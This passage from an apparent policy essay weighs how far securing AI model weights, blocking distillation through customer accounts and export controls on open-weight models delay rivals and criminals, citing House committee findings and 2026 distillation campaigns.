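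The time gained by guarding the weights is worth little to defenders who do not use it. In late September and early October, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attackers used an open-source Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model, which did not require stealing a frontier model.

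A few months help much less against biological weapons. A software company can distribute a fix in days, but developing a vaccine and producing enough of it usually takes far longer. The measured lags are also weak evidence about biology, since AISI tested only hacking and Epoch's score is general.

### Closing one route at a time

A rival can get a model's abilities by stealing the weights, distilling the model or doing the research alone, and will have them as soon as one of these succeeds. Suppose that, counting from the model's release, theft would take one month, distillation five months and independent research nine.

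| What the developer protects | Months until the rival has the abilities |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Customer accounts only | 1 |
| Weights only | 5 |
| Both | 9 |

In this example, securing the weights gains four months by itself. Stopping distillation gains another four months once the weights are secure, but nothing while they are easy to steal. Distillation therefore limits the benefit of weight security but does not eliminate it. In practice, a rival that distils a model will probably get only some of its abilities, so secure weights would protect the rest for longer.

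Protecting accounts is difficult too. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for suspicious patterns of use, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a developer that suspects the wrong customer would give an innocent person worse answers without telling them. Stricter identity checks also put off honest customers. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) said AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against ease of use, and that their efforts at prevention had had mixed success.

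The record so far is not encouraging. Anthropic described its improved defences in February, but the Alibaba campaign that began two months later was larger than the three earlier ones combined. Anthropic did detect it, though, and the larger recorded size may simply reflect better counting. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the American government's plans would frighten Chinese developers much.

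### Export controls and Chinese open models

The House committees spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the models were already widely used because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that much of this use was hard to trace. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from extracting abilities from American models.

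If that is right, better control of accounts would lengthen the lag. But the committees also found that American developers had no competitive open alternative at the price customers wanted, and their first group of recommendations is for building one. The others include sharing threat information, penalizing illicit extraction and working with allies.

Building that alternative would conflict with strict export controls on open weights. Anyone abroad can download a published model, so requiring a licence to export it would in effect mean requiring one to publish it. The argument for such a rule is that publication is the last chance to stop a dangerous model from spreading. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once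 they publish them.

The argument against the rule is that it would mostly bind the wrong companies. The open models that came closest to the frontier in hacking in 2026 were Chinese, and the US Commerce Department cannot stop a Beijing company from publishing its own work. It can restrict what American firms sell to that company. Such controls may have slowed Zhipu down, but it still released its September model while on the department's list of restricted companies. Existing export rules also do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov, 2026).

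A licence requirement for exporting closed weights, like the one in the rule the Trump administration withdrew in 2025, has a better chance of working, because an American developer still holds the weights and the government can stop it from putting copies where they are easy to steal.

The Chinese government may eventually do more than the US government to limit open models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, criminals would wait longer for open equivalents of American models, so stolen American weights would be worth more to them. The Chinese state would still have access to the Chinese models.

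### Which models are worth the expense

A developer could reasonably spend less on protecting a model that has been on sale for a year, provided its weights do not reveal too much about how the developer builds new models. Open models have probably caught up with it by then, and a thief would gain little beyond the developer's trade secrets and its customers' business.

Outsiders cannot distil an unreleased model because they cannot query it. The months before release also add to a thief's head start, and defenders have not yet begun to prepare. If the developer is using the model to speed up its own research, the thief can do the same. Mythos was in a similar position after April, since only selected partners could use it and its developer considered it too dangerous for general sale.

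Such a model is also easier to guard because it does not serve millions of customers. Until the developer wanted to sell the model, it would avoid much of the inconvenience that makes the strictest security unattractive for a commercial product.
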